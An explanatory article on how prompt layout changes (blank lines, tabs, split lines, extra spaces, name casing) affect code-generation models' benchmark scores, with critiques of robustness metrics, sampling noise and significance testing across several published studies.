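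The 1.00 scores are a useful check on the editing software. If the tab edit had scrambled the nesting of the blocks, or the line split had cut a name in half, the syntax trees would have differed. But blank lines and spacing are not part of the tree, so a function with forty blank lines between its statements would also score 1.00. On HumanEval, an edit that replaces a variable's name throughout with a random mix of letters and digits also scored 1.00 on the syntax component. Wang and colleagues warn that CodeBLEU is an imperfect measure of both naturalness and meaning.

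The check on random capitals has the same weakness. For descriptions, Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then compared the lists. Random capitals scored 1.00, a perfect match, probably because the model first converts its input to lower case. Human raters, however, found such text unnatural. The stray spaces, which break up words, scored 0.90 and 0.86.

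A more direct test of the partial-code prompts would be to append the second half of the reference solution to each edited prompt and run the unit tests. If the reference solution no longer passes, the edit has changed the task or the rules for continuing the code. For example, if the prompt is indented with tabs and the reference solution with spaces, many programs would stop with an indentation error, and the experimenter would find the problem before testing any model.

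## How is robustness scored, and how much of a score can be chance?

When each prompt has one edited version, an experimenter can compare the pass rates before and after the edit. When an edit involves chance, each prompt may have several edited versions, and a model can solve some and fail others. Wang and colleagues count the worst of five results and report three scores.

### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

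Robust Pass (RP) is the share of problems the model solves on every one of the s edited versions. With greedy decoding there is one output per version:

RP = problems solved on all s versions / all problems

If the model samples its outputs, the experimenter generates n of them for each version. The first output for every version forms one group, the second output for every version forms another, and so on up to n groups. If r is the number of groups in which all s outputs are correct, the score for a problem is

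RP@k = 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

and the final figure is the average over all problems. This is the pass@k formula with groups in place of single outputs.

Robust Drop (RD) compares this with the ordinary pass rate on the nominal prompts:

RD = (nominal pass rate − RP) / nominal pass rate

Robust Relative (RR) counts changes in both directions:

RR = (losses + gains) / all problems

A loss is a problem that the model solved in its original form but failed in at least one edited version. A gain is a problem that the model failed in its original form but solved in at least one edited version, so one lucky success is enough to count as a gain.

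CodeGen-16B-mono, the model whose code left out the unchanged list entries, solves 90 of the 164 HumanEval partial-code prompts. With blank lines inserted at random positions, it solves 75 problems in all five versions. RP is therefore 75/164, or 0.457, and RD is (90 − 75)/90, or 16.67 per cent. RR is 11.59 per cent, or 19 of the 164 problems.

The fall from 90 to 75 accounts for only 15 of those 19, so some results must have changed from wrong to right. Let *a* be the number of problems the model failed in their original form but solved on all five edited versions. Those problems are included in the 75, so there were 15 + *a* losses (right to wrong) and 4 − *a* gains (wrong to right). The *a* problems are themselves gains, so *a* can't be more than 2. The model therefore lost between 15 and 17 problems and gained between 2 and 4.

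RD and RR can rank two models in opposite orders. InCoder-1B, the smallest model in the benchmark, solves 31 of the partial-code prompts and loses about half of that score when all the format edits count together (RD 51.61 per cent). CodeGen-16B-mono loses about a third (35.56 per cent). But RR is 14.63 per cent for InCoder-1B and 25 per cent for CodeGen-16B-mono, which makes the weaker model look more robust. This happens because a model that solves few problems has few to lose, and RR divides by all 164 problems however many the model solves. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores.

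### Several edits in one score

The 35.56 per cent comes from pooling the edits in a category. Wang and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the model succeeds on every version of every edit in the category, which for format means all ten edited prompts. CodeGen-16B-mono solves at least 75 problems under each format edit alone, but only 58 under all of them together, because the edits cause failures on partly different problems.

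Categories are hard to compare when they have different numbers of prompts per problem. If random edits have five versions and deterministic ones have one, the docstring category has 38 prompts per problem and the format category has ten. The same model's pooled drop is 58 per cent for docstrings. Docstring edits may well do more harm than format edits, but the model also had 28 more chances to fail on each problem. The categories also use different nominal prompts. Scores for single edits are easier to compare, as long as the edits have the same number of versions.

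### The worst case and the average

Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-16B-mono with one to ten versions of each edit and found that the drop in score grew with the number of versions, then began to level off. It grew most for docstring and syntax edits because they can vary in more ways. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of versions, and five seemed a reasonable compromise.

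How fast the drop grows depends on how the failures are distributed across problems. Suppose a model solves 100 problems in their original form but fails on 5 per cent of all edited prompts. Those failures could all come from the same five problems or be scattered at random across the 100.

| Versions per problem | Average drop | Worst-case drop, same five problems | Worst-case drop, scattered failures |
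|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The average measures how often a stray blank line spoils an answer, while the worst case measures on how many problems the model succeeds wherever the blank lines go. RD alone can't distinguish a model that fails often from one that fails rarely but on many different problems. Both figures can be calculated from the same results, so reporting the average as well requires no extra runs.

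*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) reports a worst-case score and a less strict "partial" score, which counts a problem as solved if the model passes on at least three of its five versions.

### Change in accuracy, sensitivity and consistency

Li and colleagues make only one version per rule, so they don't need to take a worst case. Their first score is the change in accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs after the edit minus the share before it. This change is measured in percentage points, whereas RD is a fraction of the original score. A fall from 90 to 75 correct outputs out of 164 is a change of −9.1 points but an RD of 16.67 per cent, so a reader who compares one model's change in accuracy with another's RD could wrongly conclude that one model is much more fragile.

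Losses and gains cancel out in this score. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 90 problems both with and without a blank line between the docstring and the code. But RR, which counts changes in either direction, was 1.22 per cent, or two problems, so the model had lost one and gained one. Programs that a rule leaves unchanged also make the score understate the rule's effect.

Li and colleagues therefore add sensitivity:

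sensitivity = changed inputs whose result flips / all changed inputs

Sensitivity is the percentage of altered programs whose result flips, either from correct to incorrect or the reverse. If a rule alters 50 of 200 programs and six results flip, sensitivity is 12 per cent, while dividing by all 200 would give 3 per cent. On average across nine models, none of the six naming rules changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point, yet correctness flipped in 9.26 per cent of the altered samples.

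Sensitivity gives no direction, so a model that improves on ten problems gets the same score as one that fails ten more.

*SemRep* uses a consistency score, the share of samples whose results stay the same after the edit. It is close to 100 per cent minus sensitivity, but stricter, because the outcome of each individual test has to stay the same. A program that fails two tests before the edit and three after it counts as changed, although it was wrong both times. The paper tests robustness on EditBench, a collection of real requests to modify existing code, and combines layout edits with changes to wording and code structure. The open model QwQ-32B solved 50.93 per cent of the tasks before the edits and 47.22 per cent after them, but its consistency was 76.85 per cent, so results changed for nearly a quarter of the samples.

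### Scores with no edit at all

Some of that quarter may come from random sampling rather than the edits. The appendix of *SemRep* gives a sampling temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at 0.7 two runs on the same prompt will often differ.

Suppose a model solves every problem with probability 0.95 on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. An experimenter runs it once on each prompt, then runs it again on exactly the same prompts and scores the second set as if it were edited. The chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. RD is then (0.95 − 0.774)/0.95, or 18.5 per cent, with no edit at all. The other scores are affected as well:

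| Score | Value with no edit |
|---|---|
| Nominal pass rate | 95% |
| RP, five runs | 77.4% |
| RD, five runs | 18.5% |
| RR, five runs | 26.5% |
| Change in accuracy, one rerun | 0 on average |
| Sensitivity, one rerun | 9.5% |
| Consistency, one rerun | 90.5% |

Only the change in accuracy averages out to zero when flips are due to chance. Chance flips can't cancel each other in RR or sensitivity, so noise always raises these scores.

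The experimenter has to measure the noise in RD, because it can differ between models with the same pass rate. Even when the prompts are unedited, a model that solves every problem nine times in ten has an RD of 34.4 per cent. A model that always solves 80 of 100 problems and solves the other 20 half the time also has a pass rate of 90 per cent, but its RD is 10.4 per cent.

Generating more outputs doesn't remove the effect of chance either. Wang and colleagues sampled from CodeGen-16B-mono at a temperature of 0.2, with one version of each edit. The pooled format drop was 39.13 per cent with one output per prompt, 34.98 per cent with ten and 34.36 per cent with 100. Larger samples give a steadier estimate, but the formula still requires every output in a group to be correct, so one chance failure makes the whole group count as a failure. In the example with a 0.95 success rate, RP would converge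 on 77 per cent as the number of outputs grew.

Chance can be separated from the effect of an edit by running the unedited prompt as often as the edited ones, with the same settings and scoring. If RP is 77 per cent on five unedited runs and 70 per cent on five edited ones, the edit accounts for about seven points. The usual RD formula would instead compare the 70 per cent with the 95 per cent pass rate on a single unedited run, and give a drop of 26 per cent. A pooled score needs a control with the same total number of runs, which is ten for the format category.

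An experimenter who already has many outputs for the original prompt doesn't need to generate more. If c of n outputs are correct, the chance that s of them drawn at random are all correct is C(c, s) / C(n, s). With 95 correct outputs out of 100 and s = 5, the chance is 77 per cent.

Greedy decoding avoids most of the chance variation between runs, and Wang and colleagues use it for their main results. Li and colleagues also decode without sampling, and they process one prompt at a time. Running prompts in batches can slightly alter the rounding in a model's arithmetic, which occasionally changes which of two closely scored tokens is chosen. A few repeated runs on unedited prompts would show whether the outputs are identical.

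Rabbi and colleagues do not make clear whether they used greedy decoding or sampling. They describe a greedy approach, chosen to remove randomness, but list a temperature of 0.2, which normally means sampling. They also note that a non-zero temperature produces varied outputs even when the prompts are identical, which suggests that they did sample. When an edit involves no chance, such as adding a blank line after the docstring, their five versions of it are identical. They accept these duplicates and write that the results are unaffected. That is true for greedy decoding, where all five copies give the same answer. With sampling, the copies are repeated draws from one prompt, and noise alone lowers RP.

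Their three-out-of-five score has the opposite bias on problems that a model usually solves. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, at least three of five succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, so the model appears to improve even when the prompt is unchanged. Rabbi and colleagues found slightly better partial-case scores for Java after some edits to descriptions and function names, and took this as a hint that rewording a prompt can help. It might, but scoring five attempts instead of one could produce the same improvement. On problems that a model solves less than half the time, the rule lowers the score, so the net effect depends on the mix of problems.

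### Small counts and paired tests

RD divides by the number of problems the model originally solved, which is small for weak models. InCoder-1B solves 17 of the 164 ordinary HumanEval prompts, so each problem lost or gained changes its RD by 5.9 points. Several of its published drops are exactly 5.88 or −5.88 per cent, which corresponds to one problem. For CodeGen-16B-mono on the partial-code prompts, one problem changes RD by 1.1 points. Printing the counts next to the percentages would make this obvious.

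Sensitivity can also have a small denominator, since a rule may apply to few programs. The totals Li and colleagues give for the naming rules and the spacing rules don't show how many samples were used to calculate the sensitivity to any one rule.

Even with larger counts, an edit might seem harmful only because of which problems happen to be in the benchmark. A significance test can check this, and it should use the fact that the same problems appear before and after the edit. McNemar's test does so by ignoring every problem whose result stayed the same. If the edit had no overall tendency to help or harm, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With b losses and g gains, where g is the smaller number, the probability of an imbalance at least this large in either direction is

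p = 2 × [C(b+g, 0) + C(b+g, 1) + … + C(b+g, g)] / 2^(b+g)

For edits with a single version, the published scores are enough to calculate a p-value. When the docstring became a comment, CodeGen-16B-mono went from 90 problems solved to 75, and RR was 12.80 per cent, meaning that the result changed on 21 problems. Losses and gains total 21 and differ by 15, so there were 18 losses and 3 gains. This gives p = 0.0015, strong evidence of a real effect. When a blank line was added at the end of the prompt, the model went from 90 to 88, with 4 losses and 2 gains. Here p = 0.69, so a split like this would be common even if the edit did no harm on balance.

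Pairing the results by problem makes a big difference. If 90 and 75 out of 164 had come from two separate sets of problems, a standard comparison of the two rates would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

The random blank lines also left the model at 75, but the test doesn't suit that result, because 75 is a worst-case score over five versions. In the example with a 0.95 success rate and no edit, chance alone moves 21.5 per cent of problems from solved to "not solved on all five" and only 3.9 per cent from unsolved to solved on all five, so losses outnumber gains by more than five to one. With sampled outputs, the fair comparison is between the worst of five edited runs and the worst of five unedited ones. With greedy decoding, the experimenter can use a paired test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each problem's original result with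 its average over the five versions. Li and colleagues use the Wilcoxon test for a different purpose, to check whether larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones.

The study also makes many comparisons, reporting 270 changes in accuracy across nine models and 15 rules per language. If no rule had any effect, about 13 of these changes would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The bug-fixing and code-description tasks both use the 164 HumanEval problems, so their samples overlap, and a test that treats them as independent will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

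## What do blank lines, tabs and split lines do to code completion?

Wang and colleagues produced the first broad results on layout by testing nine open models that are now several generations old. Six were versions of Salesforce's CodeGen, two were versions of InCoder, made by researchers at Facebook, and one was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. The number in a name like CodeGen-16B is the model's size in billions of parameters. CodeGen's "multi" versions were trained on several programming languages, and its "mono" versions were trained further on Python.

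The models used greedy decoding to complete half-written Python functions from HumanEval and MBPP. The tables give the Robust Drop, the percentage fall in problems solved, so a negative number means the model solved more problems after the edit. Each problem has five versions with random blank lines, and the model must get all five right. The other edits have one version per problem.

Drop on HumanEval, in per cent:

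| Edit | CodeGen-16B-mono | CodeGen-6B-mono | InCoder-1B | GPT-J | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs for spaces | −2.22 | 0.00 | 22.58 | 2.44 | 2.77 |
| Longest line split | 4.44 | 3.53 | 9.68 | 2.44 | 3.69 |
| Docstring to comments | 16.67 | 16.47 | 22.58 | 21.95 | 15.55 |
| Random blank lines | 16.67 | 24.71 | 19.35 | 31.71 | 23.50 |
| Blank line after the code | 2.22 | 4.71 | 12.90 | 26.83 | 10.66 |
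| Blank line after the docstring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.23 | 2.44 | 2.64 |

Drop on MBPP, in per cent:

| Edit | CodeGen-16B-mono | CodeGen-6B-mono | InCoder-1B | GPT-J | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs for spaces | 0.90 | 0.96 | 4.69 | 0.00 | −1.71 |
| Longest line split | 2.52 | 2.11 | 14.55 | 7.02 | 3.92 |
| Docstring to comments | 7.37 | 10.94 | 22.54 | 1.75 | 8.94 |
| Random blank lines | 17.63 | 37.43 | 43.66 | 40.94 | 34.38 |
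| Blank line after the code | 8.09 | 29.17 | 24.41 | 14.62 | 20.24 |
| Blank line after the docstring | 0.18 | 3.07 | 17.84 | 12.87 | 7.01 |

### Tabs did little harm

CodeGen-16B-mono solved 92 HumanEval problems with tabs and 90 without, so TabErrors were probably rare. The model must therefore nearly always have kept using tabs.

InCoder-1B seems to be an exception, since it solved 31 HumanEval problems without tabs and 24 with them. The published scores imply that it lost 10 problems and gained 3, which is weak evidence of a real drop (McNemar's test, p = 0.09). On MBPP, which has six times as many problems, it lost 50 and gained 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. The larger InCoder-6B solved 33 more MBPP problems with tabs than without. MBPP's one-space indents are rare in real files, so tabs may have made those prompts look more like ordinary code.

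### Where the blank line goes

A blank line after the docstring had almost no effect on HumanEval scores, but a blank line after the code, where the model starts writing, lowered the nine models' scores by about 11 per cent on average. The comparison is fair because each edit adds one empty line and has only one version.

The largest loss from this edit was on MBPP, where CodeGen-6B-mono solved 521 problems from the original prompts but 369 when the prompt ended with a blank line. It lost 171 problems and gained 19, a difference that chance can't explain. With blank lines at random positions, the model solved only 326 problems on all five versions of the prompt. A result for one model on one benchmark is a poor guide to others. On HumanEval, the same model lost just 4 of 85 problems when a blank line followed the code, and on MBPP the 2B and 16B models in the same family lost less than 10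 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of MBPP to its more varied code style. Format edits as a group caused similar average pooled drops on the two collections, 45.73 per cent on MBPP and 43.30 per cent on HumanEval. But blank lines did more damage on MBPP, while turning the docstring into comments did more on HumanEval. Blank lines may do more damage on MBPP partly because its solutions are short. Half of a solution is often only a line or two, so an added blank line is more likely to land next to where the model starts writing.

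### The missing branch in sum_squares

The published example of a harmful final blank line is the HumanEval problem `sum_squares`, where CodeGen-16B-mono left out the branch for entries that should stay unchanged. The loop of the correct program is:

```python
    for i in range(len(lst)):             # prompt
        if i % 3 == 0:                    # prompt
            result.append(lst[i]**2)      # last line of the prompt
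        elif i % 4 == 0 and i % 3 != 0:   # model
            result.append(lst[i]**3)      # model
        else:                             # missing after the edit
            result.append(lst[i])         # missing after the edit
```

For the list `[1, 2, 3]`, the faulty program squares the first entry and skips the other two, so it returns 1 instead of the 6 given in the docstring. For `[-1, -5, 2, -1, -5]`, it returns −123 instead of −126. The model's answer contradicts two of the three examples in its prompt.

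Wang and colleagues include this case in a study of failures under "top perturbations" and write that the edit is especially effective when the remaining code is complicated. On HumanEval, though, a final blank line had very little effect on this model, and `sum_squares` is one of only four problems that the model no longer solved.

### Do changes to the code itself hurt more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax edits, such as rewritten loops and renamed variables. Their averages over the nine models seem to support this: HumanEval scores fell by 72.58 per cent under syntax edits and by 43.30 per cent under format edits.

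The scores for single edits give a different picture. These are the drops for CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, leaving out the four milder format edits:

| Edit | Category | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code inserted | syntax | 71.11 |
| Random blank lines | format | 16.67 |
| Docstring to comments | format | 16.67 |
| Variable renamed to random letters and digits | syntax | 14.44 |
| Variable renamed to `VAR_0` | syntax | 10.00 |
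| Operands swapped | syntax | 6.67 |
| Variable renamed by a language model | syntax | 5.56 |
| Loop rewritten | syntax | 2.22 |

This model's pooled syntax drop is 71.11 per cent, the same as its drop for dead code alone. The other five edits added nothing, because under them the model solved every problem it had solved with dead code in the prompt. The same is true of five more of the nine models, so the claim about syntax is really about dead code.

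Dead code is also an odd test of whether a model understands syntax. In the published failure, the inserted block is a loop that never runs and contains a copied `return` statement. The block sits just before the point where the model starts writing. The model added an empty line and stopped, perhaps because the `return` signaled that the function was finished.

With dead code excluded, layout edits and syntax edits have much closer effects. Random blank lines lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score more than any renaming did. Random blank lines and random names each have five versions, so neither had more chances to cause a failure. The order varies by model and benchmark. Both InCoder models lost more than half their HumanEval score when a variable got a random name, and on MBPP random names hurt CodeGen-16B-mono more than blank lines did (25.36 against 17.63 per cent).

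### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi and colleagues repeated the format edits in three other languages and added two newer models, Magicoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also used far stricter tests. HumanEval's translations into these languages have about seven tests per problem, so the team translated EvalPlus, a larger Python test set, which raised the average to more than 700. The new tests also exposed mistakes in the reference solutions, and the team had to correct 30 to 50 of them in each language.

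Their format drops, in per cent, are:

| Model | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1B | 53 | 73 | 33 |
| InCoder-6B | 36 | 57 | 31 |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 35 | 38 | 28 |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 37 | 46 | 37 |
| Magicoder-7B | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 19 | 19 |

Comparing Magicoder's 9 per cent with the pooled 35.56 per cent for CodeGen-16B-mono in Python doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away, because the two figures measure different things. The Python study requires a model to solve a problem after every edit. In Java, InCoder-1B solved 1 per cent of the problems after a line split, yet its score for the whole format category is 15 per cent, which would be impossible under the Python rule. The 15 per cent matches the average of the six separate scores, and the other rows I can check in the same way also fit an average.

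Averaged in the same way, CodeGen-16B-mono's Python results on HumanEval drop by about 6 per cent, so Magicoder's 9 per cent drop is no improvement. The four older models tested in both studies lost 8 to 15 per cent in Python and 28 to 73 per cent in the other languages. Some of this gap may come from the languages or the stricter tests, and some is probably noise, since Rabbi and colleagues apparently sampled outputs and kept the worst of five. Noise may also account for part of the 6 per cent that Magicoder lost in Java when a blank line was added after the description, a test in which all five prompts were identical.

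A few individual results look like technical faults. Splitting a line in Java lowered the scores of InCoder-1B, CodeGen-2B-multi and CodeGen-6B-multi by 94 to 98 per cent, but lowered those of the other three models by about 10 per cent. CodeGen-2B-multi's average drop in Java was 35 per cent with the longer tests and 20 per cent with the original, shorter ones, although its score on unedited prompts was the same with both. This would happen if the line-split run had malfunctioned only with the longer tests. In JavaScript, turning the description into line comments lowered InCoder-6B's score by 94 per cent and InCoder-1B's by 3 per cent.

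The C++ figures for the older models are unreliable because these models solved only 9 to 20 per cent of the unedited C++ prompts, or roughly 15 to 33 problems. With so few, the result on a single problem changes the measured drop by three to seven percentage points.

In this study, the two newer models lost much less than the older ones. On the more lenient score, which requires three successes out of five, their drops ranged from −6 to 3 per cent, so their remaining failures were mostly occasional ones on problems they usually solved. Part of the improvement may be due to less noise, since a model with more confident predictions varies less from one sample to the next.

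### One edited version per prompt

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, tested the same Python edits on four of the older models and on two from Meta, CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made one edited version of each prompt. They set the random seed to 5 to match the earlier study, but in that study 5 was the number of edited versions per prompt.

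This difference makes it possible to see how much the worst-of-five rule contributes. The drops from random blank lines on HumanEval, in per cent, were:

| Model | Worst of five versions | One version |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 10.61 | −1.49 |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 25.00 | 6.12 |
| InCoder-1B | 19.35 | 9.68 |
| GPT-J | 31.71 | 9.76 |

The average drop shrinks from about 22 per cent to 6. So even for models from 2022, one random blank line was usually harmless, and the large published drops come mostly from giving the models five chances to fail. The two studies agree much more closely on non-random edits. Both found that tabs lowered InCoder-1B's performance by 22.58 per cent and that a blank line after the code lowered GPT-J's by 26.83 per cent.

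Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 109 HumanEval problems from the unedited partial code. It solved 107 with tabs, 107 with a split line, 108 with random blank lines and 108 with a blank line after the code. The totals fell by only one or two problems, but splitting a line changed the outcome on 16. The model failed nine problems it had solved from the unedited code and solved seven it had failed.

On MBPP, blank lines again had little effect on Llama 3. Random blank lines lowered its score by 0.17 per cent and one after the code lowered it by 2.18 per cent, while GPT-J's score fell by 17.44 and 15.70 per cent. Tabs lowered Llama 3's score by 15.27 per cent, with 137 losses and 46 gains, a larger drop than they caused in any of the nine older models. Liu and colleagues don't break the failures down by error type, so an unknown share of them may be TabErrors.

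Their MBPP results for the CodeGen models and InCoder-1B can't be used for this comparison because the format rows repeat the HumanEval figures from the 2022 study.

The strangest result came from CodeLlama-7B, which solved 31 HumanEval problems from the original prompts and 92 when tabs replaced the spaces. Its MBPP score more than doubled. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to tabs and spaces. But InCoder-1B, with a seventh of the parameters, also solved 31 problems, so CodeLlama's score without tabs is the one that needs explaining. The software may have dropped a leading space when it turned the model's tokens back into text. The first generated line would then have three spaces instead of four, and Python would reject the file, while a leading tab would survive. If so, the higher score with tabs was due to a bug in the test rather than the model's sensitivity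 to whitespace.

### Bigger models solved more but did not reliably lose less

Across the three sizes of CodeGen-mono, the number of HumanEval problems solved under every format edit rose with size, but unevenly:

| Model | Solved before the edits | Solved under all format edits | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 66 | 44 | 33.33 |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 85 | 45 | 47.06 |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 90 | 58 | 35.56 |

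The 6B model solved 19 more of the original problems than the 2B model, but only one more when both had to handle all the layouts. Wang and colleagues say that larger models are more robust in the worst case, which is true of the middle column, but the smallest of the three models lost the smallest share of the problems it had originally solved.

Rabbi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size either. Format changes hurt the larger InCoder less than the smaller one in all three languages, but hurt the larger CodeGen more than the smaller one in all three. Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are about the same size as CodeGen-6B-multi and lost far less, so their advantage must come from something other than size, most likely their training.

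The CodeGen results show some sign of the same thing. On MBPP with random blank lines, the 2B model with extra Python training lost 16.67 per cent, and the 16B model without it lost 30.89 per cent. The two 6B versions don't fit this pattern, since they lost 37.43 per cent with the extra training and 40.06 per cent without it.

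## What do extra spaces and changed letter case do?

Adding a space after a dot or capitalizing a letter in a name changes the text within a line, unlike adding blank lines or tabs. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on nine open models: Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5, 7 and 32 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion).

All nine models are trained to follow instructions, but unlike many newer models, none reasons at length before answering. Li and colleagues released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

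The 1,546 inputs come from eight benchmarks and include 328 programs to repair, 328 to describe in words and 890 to translate between Java and Python. More than half of the results are therefore about translation, where the model writes in a different language from the one it reads. The effects could be larger or smaller for a different task, such as completing a half-written file.

### Most extra spaces cost little accuracy

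Each language has twelve spacing rules, which gives 24 changes in accuracy when averaged over the nine models. Fifteen of them are within half a percentage point of zero. The other nine come from five rules:

| Rule | Space goes between | Java (points) | Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S12 | operator and `;` | −0.82 | not tested |
| S14 | `(` and `)` | −1.09 | −0.72 |
| S15 | `.` and name | −1.15 | −0.62 |
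| S17 | operator and name | −1.68 | −0.95 |
| S18 | operator and name or operator | −2.90 | −1.21 |

The effects are small, but 22 of the 24 averages are negative. This is slightly weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it looks, because S17 and S18 include most of the other rules.

The largest fall for a single model was on Java, where Llama 3 8B went from solving 334 of 774 inputs (43.15 per cent) to 270 (34.88 per cent) under S18, which adds a space after every operator. Even if the edit changed the result on 154 inputs, a fifth of the total and well above this model's usual rate, there would be 109 losses and 45 gains. Under McNemar's test, chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in a million tries. The effect is therefore real, even though it is the most extreme of 270 results.

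This result doesn't generalise far. Under the same rule in Python, the same model solved 385 of 772 inputs both before and after the edit. Adding a space after the dot (`System. out. println`) lost the model 49 correct answers in Java but gained it three in Python. The reason for such a large difference between the two languages is not obvious.

The average drop of 2.90 points for S18 in Java is also spread unevenly across models. The two smaller Llamas and the two smaller DeepSeek models account for about nine-tenths of it. The three largest models lost half a point on average, and Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B improved slightly.

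Li and colleagues point out that developers sometimes announce progress on the strength of a single percentage point, so even small shifts matter. Their own Java results give a good example. Four of the models are within a point of each other on the original inputs, and S18 changes their order:

| Model | Original (%) | With S18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.01 | 53.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 57.36 | 56.33 |
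| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.36 | 56.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.24 | 56.85 |

The model that came first of the four comes last, by three points.

Sensitivity, which counts flips in either direction, averaged 8.29 per cent for the spacing rules, or about one altered input in twelve. It was above 10 per cent for S17 and S18, which add the most spaces, and S15, S14 and S12 came next. Based on the published percentages, there were about 5,240 losses and 4,320 gains among 115,236 altered inputs across the nine models, so when added spaces changed the result, they were somewhat more likely to make it worse than better.

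### Where the figure of 60 per cent comes from

Li and colleagues report that the best model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, switches between correct and incorrect predictions for 6.09 per cent of altered inputs, and for up to 60 per cent under a single rule.

The 6.09 per cent is solid. It corresponds to 916 flips among 15,042 altered inputs, with the naming and spacing rules combined.

The 60 per cent figure has no sample size. It is probably the highest result from any single experiment, which tests one rule on one benchmark. With 15 rules and four benchmarks for each input language, this model was tested in about 120 such experiments. Some rules apply to very few programs, so 60 per cent could be three inputs out of five.

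The 60 per cent could also come from a larger effect. S4, which puts a space between `]` and `)`, reduced this model's correct Python answers by a net 23, while no other model lost more than six. S12, which puts a space before a semicolon, reduced its correct Java answers by 26. Either result might include a benchmark on which most of the altered inputs flipped. When a harmless-looking space affects one model out of nine, the cause may be a quirk of that model or a fault in one run. Either way, the 60 per cent is weak evidence of how the model usually responds to spaces.

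### Changing the case of names reshuffles the results

The six naming rules hardly affect average accuracy:

| Rule | Change | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Change (points) | Range across models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Java, to snake_case | 49.74 | 49.93 | +0.19 | −0.65 to +1.68 |
| N2 | Java, to PascalCase | 49.74 | 50.06 | +0.32 | −0.39 to +1.68 |
| N3 | Java, to SCREAMING_CASE | 49.74 | 49.64 | −0.10 | −1.68 to +1.94 |
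| N4 | Python, to camelCase | 57.14 | 57.43 | +0.29 | −0.90 to +1.68 |
| N5 | Python, to PascalCase | 57.14 | 56.85 | −0.29 | −1.94 to +1.55 |
| N6 | Python, to SCREAMING_CASE | 57.14 | 56.29 | −0.85 | −2.85 to +0.78 |

N2's average of +0.32 is the best of any rule in the study. The averages in this table do not show that the models respond to the case of names. Their sensitivity to these rules was 9.26 per cent, slightly higher than for the spacing rules.

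The losses and gains cancel almost exactly. These totals over all six naming rules follow from the published scores, with the spacing sensitivity alongside:

| Model | Naming sensitivity (%) | Losses | Gains | Spacing sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 11.48 | 130 | 127 | 10.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.68 | 101 | 138 | 10.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.43 | 123 | 88 | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 7.73 | 80 | 93 | 7.07 |
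| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.95 | 81 | 97 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8.27 | 83 | 102 | 5.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 9.88 | 131 | 91 | 8.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.95 | 115 | 86 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 8.95 | 105 | 96 | 6.26 |
| All nine | 9.26 | 949 | 918 | 8.29 |

Out of 20,169 altered inputs, the models lost 949 correct answers and gained 918. All three Qwen models did slightly better on balance with the unusual names, and all three DeepSeek models slightly worse. I wouldn't read much into this difference, because the same programs appear under several rules and their results tend to be correlated.

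These changes can improve results as arbitrarily as they worsen them. The translation that was corrected by adding a space before `factorial` had originally failed because the model named its factorial function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`. The space added no information about factorials, but it changed the model's output, and the new version happened to avoid the mistake.

Among the changes of naming style, models were least sensitive to switches between camelCase and snake_case (N1 and N4), the two usual styles for functions and variables. Putting Python names in SCREAMING_CASE lowered average accuracy the most, with six models scoring lower and two scoring higher.

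Departures from the usual style are not rare in real code. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that 77.8 per cent of names were in camelCase in Java repositories on GitHub with no sign of help from language models, compared with 85.6 per cent in those whose commit messages mentioned such help. JavaScript, TypeScript and Go showed the same pattern. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the models caused the difference. Still, a programmer whose Java file uses snake_case is a plausible user, so N1 is a fairly realistic test.

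### Names that the tokenizer splits differently

Changing the case of a name sometimes alters how a tokenizer divides it, and sometimes only adds or removes an underscore. Li and colleagues compared these two situations in the large models. They checked whether each name's pieces, ignoring spaces and underscores, stayed the same after the edit. The pieces of `sortedLst` change because `L` and `st` become a single `lst`.

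| Model | Rules | Sensitivity, same pieces (%) | Sensitivity, different pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | naming | 8.13 | 11.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | naming | 6.58 | 10.57 |
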